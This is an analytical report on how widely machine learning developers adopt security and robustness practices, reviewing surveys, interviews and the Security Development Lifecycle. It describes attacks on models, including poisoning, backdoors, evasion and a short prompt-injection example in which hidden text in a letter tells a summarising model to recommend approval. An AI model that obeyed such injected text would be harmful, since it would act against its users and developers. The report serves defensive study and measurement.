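# Security and robustness practice in machine learning development

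## What counts as security and robustness practice, and how can its spread be measured?

Machine learning security is the protection of a model, its data and the systems around it from people who want to misuse, corrupt or steal them. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, whether by accident or because an attacker designed them that way. To improve both, developers check their data, restrict access, test their own models with attacks, and monitor them once they are in use.

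Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models and defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,354 references on the subject between 2021 and July 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Far fewer researchers have studied what developers do about such attacks.

### Ordinary security, attacks on the model, and failures without an attacker

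A bank might train a model on past loans to predict whether an applicant will default. The data would include each borrower's income, debts, and repayment history, and whether they repaid the loan.

A thief might use a stolen password to copy the bank's applicant database. This is an ordinary computer security problem that the bank would face even without machine learning. An applicant might instead work out which entries on the form raise the score and fill in the form accordingly. This exploits a weakness in what the model learned and requires no break-in. The model can also fail without an attacker, for example if a recession causes people who would have repaid in the training years to default and the model keeps approving them.

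Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinctions. They leave attacks on the platform beneath a model to traditional cybersecurity, and they exclude inaccuracy and other flaws that cause harm without an adversary. They also use "robustness" to mean withstanding attacks, which is narrower than the sense above. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that they did not separate failures caused by an attacker from failures that happen without one. So a respondent who says "yes, we secure our models" may mean a firewall, a defence against manipulated inputs, or a test on last year's data.

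Even a well-placed defender sometimes can't tell whether a model is behaving oddly because of an attack or because it has met something real and new. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, explain in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that this ambiguity may arise because a model's job is statistical. They also found that weaknesses were often in the hand-written code that combined the outputs of several models, which makes it hard to separate machine learning security from ordinary software security too.

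The model can be written as a function f with learned parameters ω. Training adjusts ω until f(X, ω) matches Y, where X is the past applications and Y is their outcomes. The bank then feeds in new applications Xₜ and hopes that f(Xₜ, ω) ≈ Yₜ, where Yₜ is their eventual outcomes. Grosse and colleagues use this notation for the first four attacks described here. This report adds prompt injection and distribution shift.

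- Poisoning corrupts X or Y before training. A broker who supplies some of the bank's historical records could slip in invented customers of a certain profile who all repaid. A backdoor is a variant in which the model misbehaves only when a chosen pattern appears in the input.
- Evasion alters Xₜ after training, so that f gives a wrong output. The altered input is an adversarial example. In one demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.
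- Model stealing means copying f without permission by querying it many times. A rival lender could submit thousands of invented applications and train its own model on the answers.
- Membership inference means querying f to find out whether a record x belongs to X. Somebody who enters a neighbour's details and gets an unusually confident answer has a hint that the neighbour once borrowed from this bank.
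- Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model then follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. The loan classifier reads no prose, so it is safe from this. If the bank adds a language model to summarise applicants' letters, a line of white text in a letter could tell it to recommend approval.
- Distribution shift is a change between the training data and the data in use. The recession is an example: the new applications may look much like the old ones while the outcomes that go with them have changed.

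### Practices from first plan to retirement

Lists of good practice differ partly because there is no agreed set of stages in the AI lifecycle. In its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, the UK government acknowledges that international frameworks don't define the lifecycle consistently, and it uses five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a European standard, has 13 principles under the same five headings.

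The bank's work starts with threat modelling, before anyone collects data. According to Evtimov and colleagues, designers consider who might want to abuse the system, what those people are capable of, how they would do it and how large the overall risk is. Possible abusers here would include applicants, brokers on commission, rival lenders and the bank's own staff. Under the UK Code, this exercise should cover attacks specific to machine learning. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from the model's outputs.

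During data collection, the matching practice is to check provenance, including where each batch of records came from and who could have changed it on the way, and to look for implausible clusters. At training time, the bank will probably use other people's code, and perhaps a model someone else has trained. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened, while safe formats hold little besides the model's numbers. Another practice at this stage is access control, which limits who can change the training data and code, and who can copy the model weights. Anyone who has these learned numbers can run the model.

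Before release, the bank should test the model on shifted data, such as applicants from a region or a bad economic year missing from the training set. It should also arrange red-teaming, in which staff or outsiders deliberately try to make the system fail, for example by getting a hopeless loan approved or copying the model through the application form. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

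Once the model is deployed, access control also applies to its users. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who sees only a classifier's answers can now typically evade it with fewer than 1,000 queries, so a cap on queries offers some protection. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that even attackers who knew every component of the system seldom succeeded on the first attempt, and they suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They aim to make attacks harder because they regard perfect security as usually impossible.

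The bank also needs to monitor the model in operation. It logs inputs and outputs, compares them with the training data, and checks predicted defaults against actual ones, which may take months to appear. An incident response plan sets out who may switch the model off, what replaces it, and how staff find the affected loans. ETSI's list also includes security updates and ends with proper disposal of the data and the model.

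### The Security Development Lifecycle

Developers of ordinary software established a comparable routine in the early 2000s, and later studies compare machine learning practice against it. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red struck Microsoft's web server. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), written by Microsoft staff, traces the attack to a one-line error in code that ran by default. The error allowed a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than the program has reserved memory for and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. A second worm, Nimda, prompted a public advisory that September (listed in the bibliography of O'Reilly's *Security Development Lifecycle*). In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known bugs. This led to the Security Development Lifecycle,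 or SDL, which the company launched in July 2004, as its security manager Steve Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*.

Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, set out the phases:

1. Requirements. A central security team gives each product an adviser, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy".
2. Design. The product team documents its attack surface, meaning the parts that an outsider can reach, and does threat modelling component by component.
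3. Implementation. Developers follow coding standards, review each other's code, run tools that scan it for known kinds of error, and fuzz the program, which means feeding it malformed inputs to see what breaks.
4. Verification. A "security push" adds more review and testing, including of old code that nobody has touched for this version.
5. Release. A team independent of the developers carries out a Final Security Review.
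6. Servicing. The company patches newly found flaws and holds a post-mortem on them.

Microsoft's security team ranked threat modelling highest among these steps, by consensus rather than measurement. It considered late attack tests a poor way to find bugs. Lipner and Howard argue that if testers find many flaws at the final review, the earlier phases have failed and the team should go back to them. The same reasoning would apply to a developer whose only practice is red-teaming in the month before launch.

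In 2005, Lipner and Howard said it was too early to make conclusive claims about how well the SDL worked. Siva Kumar and colleagues later cited a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and a 91% fall between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005. I think these figures are encouraging but well short of proving that the SDL worked, because they are before-and-after comparisons of Microsoft's products, relayed by Microsoft's staff, and the number of reported flaws depends on how hard outsiders look for them.

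In 2020, machine learning clearly lacked several parts of this routine. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who interviewed 28 organisations, listed a shared catalogue of attacks, secure-coding guidance and incident playbooks among the missing parts. The research organisation MITRE now maintains such a catalogue, ATLAS, and Vassilev and colleagues take several of their cases from it. Other parts of the routine are hard to apply to models. Evtimov and colleagues found serious difficulties even with checking for invalid inputs and patching, both basic in ordinary software. Patching is difficult because a model's mistake doesn't come from a faulty line of code that a programmer can correct.

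### Four kinds of evidence

Lipner and Howard admitted that reliable measures of security are very hard to devise, so Microsoft tracked proxies such as the share of engineers with training and the rate at which people found flaws in released products. Measuring how common a practice is among machine learning developers also requires proxies.

Self-report surveys record what people say they do, without checking it. They are cheap, and they can cover private systems, like the bank's, that no outsider can inspect. But the people who answer may not be representative. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and direct messages in online communities, one of them devoted to a toolkit for adversarial robustness. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had not encountered the topic or thought it irrelevant to their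 area. Such people probably have few defences in place, so their absence would inflate the reported level of practice. Nobody knows how many others ignored the invitation for the same reasons.

Interviews are better than surveys for finding out what an answer means, because the interviewer can ask what "secure" refers to and put the same question to a developer and a security officer. But interview samples are small. With 28 organisations, one changed answer moves a percentage by 3.6 points. At a result of 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 points either way if the sample were random, compared with about 8 points for a survey of 139. Neither sample was random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

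In an artefact audit, researchers inspect published models, code or documents. This method doesn't rely on people's memory or candour, and others can repeat the count. Some practices are easier to audit than others. Researchers can identify a file format from the file, but they can see a robustness test only if the developer wrote it up, so a missing entry may mean no test or no write-up. Monitoring and incident response leave almost no public trace. Audits also miss models that are never published, such as a bank's loan model.

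Outside tests and incident records come closest to measuring whether protection works. If a tester gets past a defence, the defence has a weakness. For example, researchers evaded the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training an imitation of its model and using what they learned against the real one. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration, not an attack in the wild. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a better tester might have succeeded. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers tailored attacks to 13 published defences and got past all of them.

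Incident records contain only what somebody noticed and disclosed. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. That count is solid evidence that people try evasion, but it excludes attempts that went undetected. A study of a commercial phishing detector has a similar gap. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages, about 2%, but the detector had marked all of those pages as uncertain, so the sample would have excluded any page that fooled it completely.

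### What the percentage is a percentage of

Even when the count is perfect, the measured rate of adoption can vary several-fold depending on the denominator. Suppose ten organisations publish 100 models, which users download a million times in a year. Six small organisations publish five models each and red-team all of them, and these models account for 100,000 of the downloads. The other four organisations do no red-teaming. The adoption rate is then 60% if measured by organisation, 30% by model and 10% by download.

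| What is counted | With red-teaming | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Models | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Downloads | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |

All three shares are correct. The first measures how habits have spread among developers, and the second describes the stock of models. The third is closest to what users are exposed to, but downloads don't match users exactly, because one person may download a file fifty times and one download may end up in a product with a million customers. If one of the six developers were popular, the order of the three shares could easily reverse.

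The wording of the question matters as much. If each of the six organisations red-teams only one of its five models, all six can still truthfully answer "yes, we do red-teaming". The share of organisations that red-team stays at 60%, while the share of models that are red-teamed drops to 6%.

Real figures for the SDL show the same thing. Michael Howard told eWeek (*Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*) that the process was mandatory for about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. That figure gives Windows the same weight as a minor utility, and it measures what was required rather than whether teams complied. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that 122 organisations had adopted the SDL in some form, but they give no total from which to calculate a share.

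Some models should perhaps be left out of the denominator. Microsoft exempted certain stand-alone programs from the SDL, such as games for very young children, and ETSI's standard leaves out systems that academics build only for research and will never deploy. A public model library holds many such experiments alongside finished products. Including these experiments lowers the measured rate of practices like incident response, which an abandoned student project doesn't need.

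## How many organisations say they protect their machine learning systems?

In 2020, three of 25 organisations (12%) told interviewers that they secured their machine learning systems. In a survey published in January 2026, 64% of respondents had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. Practice has probably improved, but much of the difference is because the two studies used different questions and different respondents. None of the surveys discussed here drew a random sample of organisations that build machine learning systems.

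### Interviews with 28 organisations

The 12% comes from Siva Kumar and colleagues, the Microsoft team that compared machine learning with the Security Development Lifecycle. At each of 28 organisations, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person in smaller organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. The team chose organisations with fairly mature investments in machine learning, mostly in the United States and Europe, and left out start-ups. They don't explain how they found the organisations.

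Three organisations answered that they secure their machine learning systems today, and 22 answered that they don't. Another three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. Excluding those three, 88% (22 of 25) answered "no". In their text, Siva Kumar and colleagues describe the same 22 as lacking the right tools and looking for guidance, which is slightly different from not securing their systems. An organisation that screens its training data by hand might still feel it lacks the right tools, and it's unclear whether it would have answered "yes" or "no".

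The paper's introduction gives the result as 25 of 28. The team may have counted the three government bodies as unprotected to get that figure, although they don't say so. Including them hardly changes the percentage, which is 88% without them and 89% with them. If all three were in fact well protected, the share would be 22 of 28, or 79%. Two of the paper's tables also have totals of 29 instead of 28. One lists the organisations by sector, and the other lists which attack would hurt each organisation most, a question that allowed only one answer. Perhaps the team counted one organisation twice. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion, but they mean the percentages aren't exact.

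Ten organisations chose poisoning as the most damaging attack, six chose model stealing, four model inversion, four backdoors, three membership inference and two adversarial examples. None chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain. Siva Kumar and colleagues think poisoning may have ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day of its launch.

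All 28 organisations considered the security of AI important to their business. Yet only five reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware.

Many organisations in the sample do work that requires them to take security seriously. Ten were in cybersecurity, and others were in healthcare, government and banking. They should be better protected than the average user of machine learning, so if the sample is biased, it probably makes practice in 2020 look better than it was.

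### Surveys of practitioners in 2021 and 2022

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) studied individual practitioners in *"I never thought about securing my machine learning systems"*. Later papers give different numbers of participants, 83 according to Grosse and colleagues and 72 according to Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Both papers report that awareness of security was low overall. According to Grosse and colleagues, people who developed models scored higher than people who only applied them. The score measured knowledge of machine learning security and general cybersecurity together, so it can't show what share of organisations have defences.

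Grosse and colleagues asked their own 139 participants something more concrete: had anyone already got round their AI-based workflows, products or systems? Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes. The questionnaire then asked them to describe the worst case in their own words, and most of the answers turned out to concern something other than an attack on a model:

| What the 24 people described | Replies | Share of all 139 |
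|---|---|---|
| An attack on a model (three evasion, two poisoning) | 5 | 3.6% |
| A data breach or privacy leak | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other attacks, such as criminals using the servers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

Even five is a generous count. Two of the three evasion cases concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job applicants tailored their applications to the system. In the clearest case of poisoning, workers labelling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

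The 3.6% also depends on which participants are counted. Up to 35 were academics without industry experience. If none of the five cases came from them, the share among the rest would be 4.8%. Many others worked on models that nobody could yet have attacked in use, because the models were still in development or being prepared for release. Only about 50 to 60 participants had models that had been in production for a year or more (the paper's count and percentage differ slightly). If all five cases came from this group, its rate would be 8% to 10%.

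About half of the participants rated their risk of an attack in the coming 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. Grosse and colleagues had also asked participants, before mentioning any particular attack, to name the most pressing security challenge in their daily work with AI. They labelled the replies by theme and counted 52 mentions of worries about data, many of them vague, 35 of ordinary security such as user access, and 21 of attacks on models. This fits the 2020 interviews, where the emphasis was also on traditional security.

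Later questions described particular attacks and asked how relevant they were. Poisoning again ranked highest, but the researchers couldn't shuffle the order of the attacks, and they suspect that participants got tired after the first one, which was poisoning. They also included an invented threat, in which tampered data deletes a model after training. Most participants rated it well below the real attacks, but some were highly concerned about it, and a few answers in any such survey will be unreliable in this way.

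### Who had more safeguards

Grosse and colleagues asked participants which security measures their organisations had. The options included documentation, guidelines, plans for failing safely, a human who reviews the model's decisions, incident response and security testing. Participants reported about three of the seven possible measures on average. An organisation could reach three with documentation, guidelines and a human reviewer, none of which would stop somebody from copying its model.

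Organisations tended to have more measures if they had experienced a circumvention (p = 0.012), expected an attack (p = 0.013), or had had models in use for longer (p = 0.004). A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. The size of the organisation made no measurable difference. Organisations may learn from being attacked, or those with incident response and security testing may notice attacks that others miss. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

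Knowledge also mattered, though less clearly than the paper's main text suggests. Eighty-two per cent of participants said they had taken a lecture or an intense course in machine learning, 34.5% in security and 28.7% in adversarial machine learning, and 17.3% had done so in all three. These figures don't include what people learned on the job.

The 40 participants who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning reported an average of 3.45 measures, compared with 2.72 for the other 99. The main text gives a p-value of 0.0024 for this difference, but the appendix gives 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The appendix figure is probably correct, because recalculating from the test statistic reported there gives about 0.05.

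Kakkad and colleagues later studied a similar link between training and concern in a much smaller sample. They recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a post on a university's alumni message board. Twenty-four people responded, and the researchers selected 12 who worked in machine learning or security. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Participants with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning had no significant link with concern.

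This result agrees with the larger survey, in which respondents who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning were more concerned. It is weak evidence, though, because the researchers ran six such tests on 12 people. Some of the percentages also don't fit a sample of that size. About 95% had reportedly worked with machine learning algorithms, but 11 of the 12 would be 92% and all 12 would be 100%. The paper appeared in 2026, but recruitment began in 2023, so it isn't good evidence of current practice.

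### How far chance could move these results

The usual formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of answers. For 22 of 25 organisations, p is 0.88 and the formula gives 75% to 101%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula avoids this problem by pulling the estimate towards 50% when n is small:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

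For 22 of 25, the middle of the interval is then 0.83 and the distance to either end is 0.13. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Result | Observed share | 95% interval, if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that don't secure their systems (22 of 25) | 88% | 70% to 96% |
| Practitioners who reported a circumvention (24 of 139) | 17% | 12% to 24% |
| Practitioners who described an attack on a model (5 of 139) | 3.6% | 1.5% to 8% |
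| Professionals who had met a vulnerability (5 of 12) | 42% | 19% to 68% |

The second and third intervals don't overlap, although both come from the same 139 people. The estimate therefore depends more on whether we count every "yes" or only the attacks that somebody could identify than on sampling error.

Because these samples weren't random, the real error could be much larger. Suppose organisations without defences were five times as likely as the others to agree to an interview, because they hoped for advice from Microsoft. Correcting for that would reduce the 22 without defences to 4.4, against three with them, and the true share without defences would be 59%, well outside the interval. If protected organisations were more willing to talk, the sample would understate that share.

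### The World Economic Forum's survey

These results all either date from before most organisations used language models daily or are based on only a handful of people. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 have far larger samples, but they mostly cover the AI an organisation uses, whether or not it built that AI itself.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) shows the sharpest rise. The share of respondents who said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 64% includes 40% whose organisations review their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations assess them once. About a third had no such process in 2026.

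The 804 respondents came from 92 countries. AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences* describes them as senior executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector. These people are near the top of their organisations, so they know which processes officially exist but may not know how often anybody follows them. The rise of 27 percentage points in a year is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but a change in who answered could account for some of it.

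The World Economic Forum asked a yes-or-no question about AI tools in general. The bank with the loan model could answer "yes" if someone in purchasing reads the supplier's security paperwork before the bank buys a chatbot, even if its own loan model has no protection against applicants who game the form. Another bank might attack its loan model every month to test it but let staff sign up for any chatbot, and it would have to answer "no". The 64% is good evidence that many large organisations now at least look at AI tools before adopting them, but weak evidence about whether they defend the models themselves.

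### British businesses

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has the best sample. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 randomly selected businesses and 1,085 charities by telephone and online, and weighted the answers to match the population. The survey excluded sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence.

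Thirty-one per cent of the businesses were using, adopting or actively considering AI. Of these, 24% had cybersecurity practices or processes to manage the risks of using it. Among charities, 25% were using, adopting or considering AI, and 27% of those had such practices or processes. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a third of businesses had no plans to introduce them.

Because this sample was random, the 24% has a meaningful margin of error. If Ipsos asked everyone the question, about 650 businesses would have answered, and the margin would be roughly three percentage points either way. If it asked only half the sample, as it did with some other questions, the margin would be closer to five. Weighting widens it somewhat further.

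The larger uncertainty is in the denominator, because the group includes businesses that are only thinking about AI and have little to protect yet. If 60 out of every 100 businesses in the group used AI, and these included all 24 with protective practices, the rate among users would be 40%. Measured against all British businesses, the rate is 24% of 31%, or about 7%.

A rate of 24% is also low compared with the rates for ordinary security measures. DSIT found that 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 47% used two-factor authentication, where a password alone isn't enough to log in. These priorities make some sense, since 38% of businesses had experienced phishing in the past year.

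Differences in organisation size probably explain much of the gap between the World Economic Forum's 64% and DSIT's 24%. More than half of the businesses in DSIT's British sample had fewer than ten employees, while the Forum classes employers with up to 1,000 staff as small. In the British survey, 72% of businesses with at least 250 employees had carried out a cybersecurity risk assessment, compared with 30% of businesses overall. If AI practices follow the same pattern, big organisations could be close to the Forum's figure and small ones far below it. The surveys also asked different questions, and the Forum's respondents only needed a check before deployment to be counted.

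DSIT's number is the one to use for describing a whole economy, but it doesn't separate developers from other businesses that use AI. A hairdresser who writes adverts with a chatbot and a company that trains medical models both count as businesses that use AI.

### Leaders and practitioners in the SANS survey

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked about formal programmes instead of single checks. Its *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 IT and security professionals worldwide and a separate group of 57 security chiefs and other senior leaders. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk management programme. Among the professionals, 36% said the same, and 43% said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing policies.

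Bromiley argues that the 14-point gap is a real difference in perception, since both groups answered identically worded questions. He suggests that either the programmes exist mainly on paper or the two groups mean different things by "formal". Both explanations are plausible, and either would be a reason for caution about the Forum's survey of leaders, but the evidence for the gap is weaker than he implies.

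With only 57 leaders, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 28 points, again assuming random samples. The leaders and practitioners were separate groups, so they may have worked at different organisations, some with programmes and some without. According to Bromiley, some leaders claimed both to have a formal programme and to be in the early stages of writing policy. The practitioners' answers add up to 101%, which rounding could explain if each person chose one option. If leaders could choose several, their 50% isn't directly comparable with the practitioners' 36%.

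The share of practitioners with a formal programme barely changed, from 35% in 2025 to 36% in 2026, during the year in which the Forum recorded its jump. Both results can be right, because an organisation can add a security check for new AI tools in a few weeks, whereas a programme needs staff, rules and somebody in charge.

Other answers in the SANS survey support this reading. Over one year, the share of organisations that run AI-specific assessments of outside suppliers rose from 57% to 69%, and the share that trust suppliers to manage their own AI risk without an audit rose from 27% to 47%. Bromiley concludes that some of the assessments must be form-filling.

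When shown a list of AI-enabled attack techniques, 42% of respondents ticked "adversarial attacks on AI models" as something they had observed or experienced. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues had found identifiable attacks in only 3.6% of their sample. Attacks have very likely become more common since then, but ticking a box is also much easier than describing a case. In the 2022 survey, only five of the 24 people who said "yes" went on to describe an attack on a model. Without descriptions, nobody can tell how many of the 42% would pass the same check.

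A formal programme may cover legal compliance, the choice of suppliers, and staff who paste confidential documents into chatbots, yet include no test of whether a model resists manipulated inputs. The survey also leaned towards organisations already committed to AI, because all 536 respondents worked somewhere that was implementing it or planning to.

### Surveys about AI-written code and surveys by sellers

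Many recent surveys with "AI" and "security" in the title are about code written by language models. If the bank's programmers use an AI assistant to build its website, the assistant may introduce a flaw that lets a thief read the customer database. This is an ordinary security problem, like a stolen password, and it does not change how safe the loan model is. The share of companies that check AI-written code therefore measures how carefully they write software, not whether they protect their machine learning systems.

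According to the World Economic Forum, 77% of organisations have adopted AI for cybersecurity, mainly to detect phishing, intrusions and unusual user behaviour. A company can do this and still leave its own models open to attack. A phishing detector is itself a model that attackers want to evade, so using one gives a company another system to protect.

Surveys by companies that sell security deserve less weight. These companies benefit from results that make a danger look large and common, often recruit respondents from their own customers and readers, and choose which answers to publish. The SANS survey has some of these weaknesses. The security company Backslash sponsored it, SANS itself sells training, and one of the survey's headline findings is that AI has changed the training needs of 73% of teams. The survey is better than most because it gives its sample sizes and the wording of key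 questions. Its flat trend in formal programmes is also more credible than its percentages, because a constant bias would largely cancel out between years.

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 firms that sell AI security services, out of 127 contacted, between November 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-two per cent knew of the UK's code of practice for AI security, and half referred to it when creating or selling services. About half attributed weak client interest to a belief that existing security is enough or that a breach is unlikely.

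The market for AI security is small but growing. DSIT's studies identified 66 providers in 2025 and 111 in 2026, though part of that increase may come from a more thorough search. Of the 50 providers asked, 70 per cent said that more demand from clients would encourage them to expand what they offer. This suggests that most organisations do not yet pay other firms to protect their models, although some large developers probably do the work in-house.

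## Why do developers leave known defences out?

Organisations that leave their models undefended may be neglecting a real danger, or they may be right that attackers can't reach the models or that a defence would cost more than the attacks it stops. Interviews with practitioners mostly point to neglect. Studies of deployed systems and real attackers suggest that this neglect did many organisations little harm, at least before language models began to read text written by strangers.

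### Developers who had never considered the attacks

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies don't use the defences that researchers have published. They recruited on the freelancing website Upwork with an advertisement that didn't mention security or privacy, so it shouldn't have attracted people with a special interest in either. The participants did work such as forecasting sales, classifying images and transcribing calls. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence.

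One of the three main causes Mink and colleagues found was that nothing in the participants' jobs or training led them to learn about defences. They learned what a project, a degree or a compliance course required, and company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three people had come across attacks on models at university, but none could describe a defence concretely. Only one participant, who worked for a military contractor, recalled a task that involved protecting a model from attack.

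Participants also couldn't assess the risk. They measured accuracy before release and sometimes tried odd inputs, but only one had tested a model against attacks, and none watched for attacks on models in use. One participant, whose company let outsiders query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to create adversarial examples, when queries alone can be enough. Another worked on models that predict credit scores and property prices for clients, and expected the security team to stop any attack first. But a client with a valid login could extract information about the training data through ordinary queries.

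The third cause was how companies were organised and what they rewarded. Machine learning staff rarely worked with security staff, and often nobody was responsible for protecting the models. One participant said their projects left "no time nor energy" for defences. Another said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy, because mistakes cost it money. Many participants would have looked for a ready-made defence in software they already used, but none knew of one.

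The study can't show how common each obstacle is, and Mink and colleagues didn't intend it to. Freelancers probably have less contact with a company's security team than permanent staff do. The interviewers also asked about "roadblocks", which assumes that the defences ought to be there. An engineer who had weighed the risk and rejected a defence would therefore look like someone facing an obstacle, and the bank may be an example. But this can't explain most of the results, because people who have never heard of an attack can't have decided that it's unlikely.

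### Attacks on models mistaken for break-ins

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 practitioners at European start-ups to draw their systems and mark where an attacker could strike. All the companies had fewer than 200 employees, and two multinationals refused to take part. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says the COVID-19 pandemic forced them online, so 2020 is more likely.

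Participants often moved from discussing attacks on a model to discussing ordinary break-ins. One began with evasion and ended with who held the cryptographic keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious Python code, when the researchers meant a form of poisoning. People who think this way will probably respond with better access control, which does not stop a legitimate user from submitting a manipulated input.

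Some start-ups were also better protected than their staff realised. All 13 participants who mentioned any protection named ordinary measures such as encryption or passwords. In eight interviews, participants also mentioned steps that make attacks on models harder, such as retraining or having a person check the model's decisions. The start-ups had often introduced these steps to improve quality, so a survey about "defences" could easily miss them.

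Seven of the 15 participants doubted that attackers would have the motive or the ability. One, who worked in medicine, couldn't see what anyone would gain from fooling the model. This could be sound judgement or a lack of imagination, and there is no way to know which from an interview. One participant who worked in cybersecurity had already seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, though without the systematic methods that researchers study.

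### Models that outsiders can't reach

The most common reason practitioners gave for dismissing an attack was often that nobody could carry it out. In the 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to explain why each attack was or wasn't relevant to them. Fifty-one explained why poisoning had low relevance, and the researchers tagged 14 of the reasons as a lack of outside access to the data. "No one can access the training samples," one participant wrote. The same reason came up 11 times in 49 replies about evasion. Participants also doubted that an attacker would have a motive, a reason that came up eight times for poisoning and seven for evasion.

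Some of these replies were convincing. One organisation gathered its training data in its own clinical studies, which left outsiders little chance to interfere. But five of the replies about evasion were confused, because they referred to the training data, which an evasion attack doesn't alter.

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their AI systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Of the 203 who answered all four questions about access, about a third said outsiders had no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. About 44% let outsiders submit inputs and see the results.

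Attack researchers usually assume more access than developers give outsiders. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that the team compared with its survey, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. But 71.6% of the 271 participants said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which the strongest evasion attacks require. Evasion without access to the model was possible in 34.6% of cases. Nine of the 11 published attacks of this kind needed at least 100 queries, and about 29% of participants allowed that many.

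These figures probably understate the exposure. The questionnaire grouped clients with employees as insiders, so a dishonest customer could still have access to a model reported as closed to "third parties". Among participants whose training data outsiders couldn't reach, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant records before the company collected them. Nearly half of all participants also adapted models that someone else had trained, and those models could already contain backdoors.

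Participants' knowledge of AI security had no measurable influence on how much access outsiders had to the models. This suggests that many models were hard to reach because of how the business used them, not because somebody had decided to protect them.

### What attackers do instead

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that practitioners gave these defences low priority because real attackers use simple tactics. In many of the attacks that researchers study, an attacker with a copy of the model computes gradients, which show how a tiny change to each part of an input would alter the model's output. The attacker then uses the gradients to find a very small change that produces a wrong answer.

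Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence of an incident involving such an attack. They then examined a security company's phishing detector, apparently the one that Vassilev and colleagues describe. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used tricks known for decades.

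The model is also only one part of the system an attacker faces. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the upper ones block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning, which most attack papers target, is mostly useful in the last layer, and few events reach it. The filter doesn't respond instantly, and its verdict depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message made the difference.

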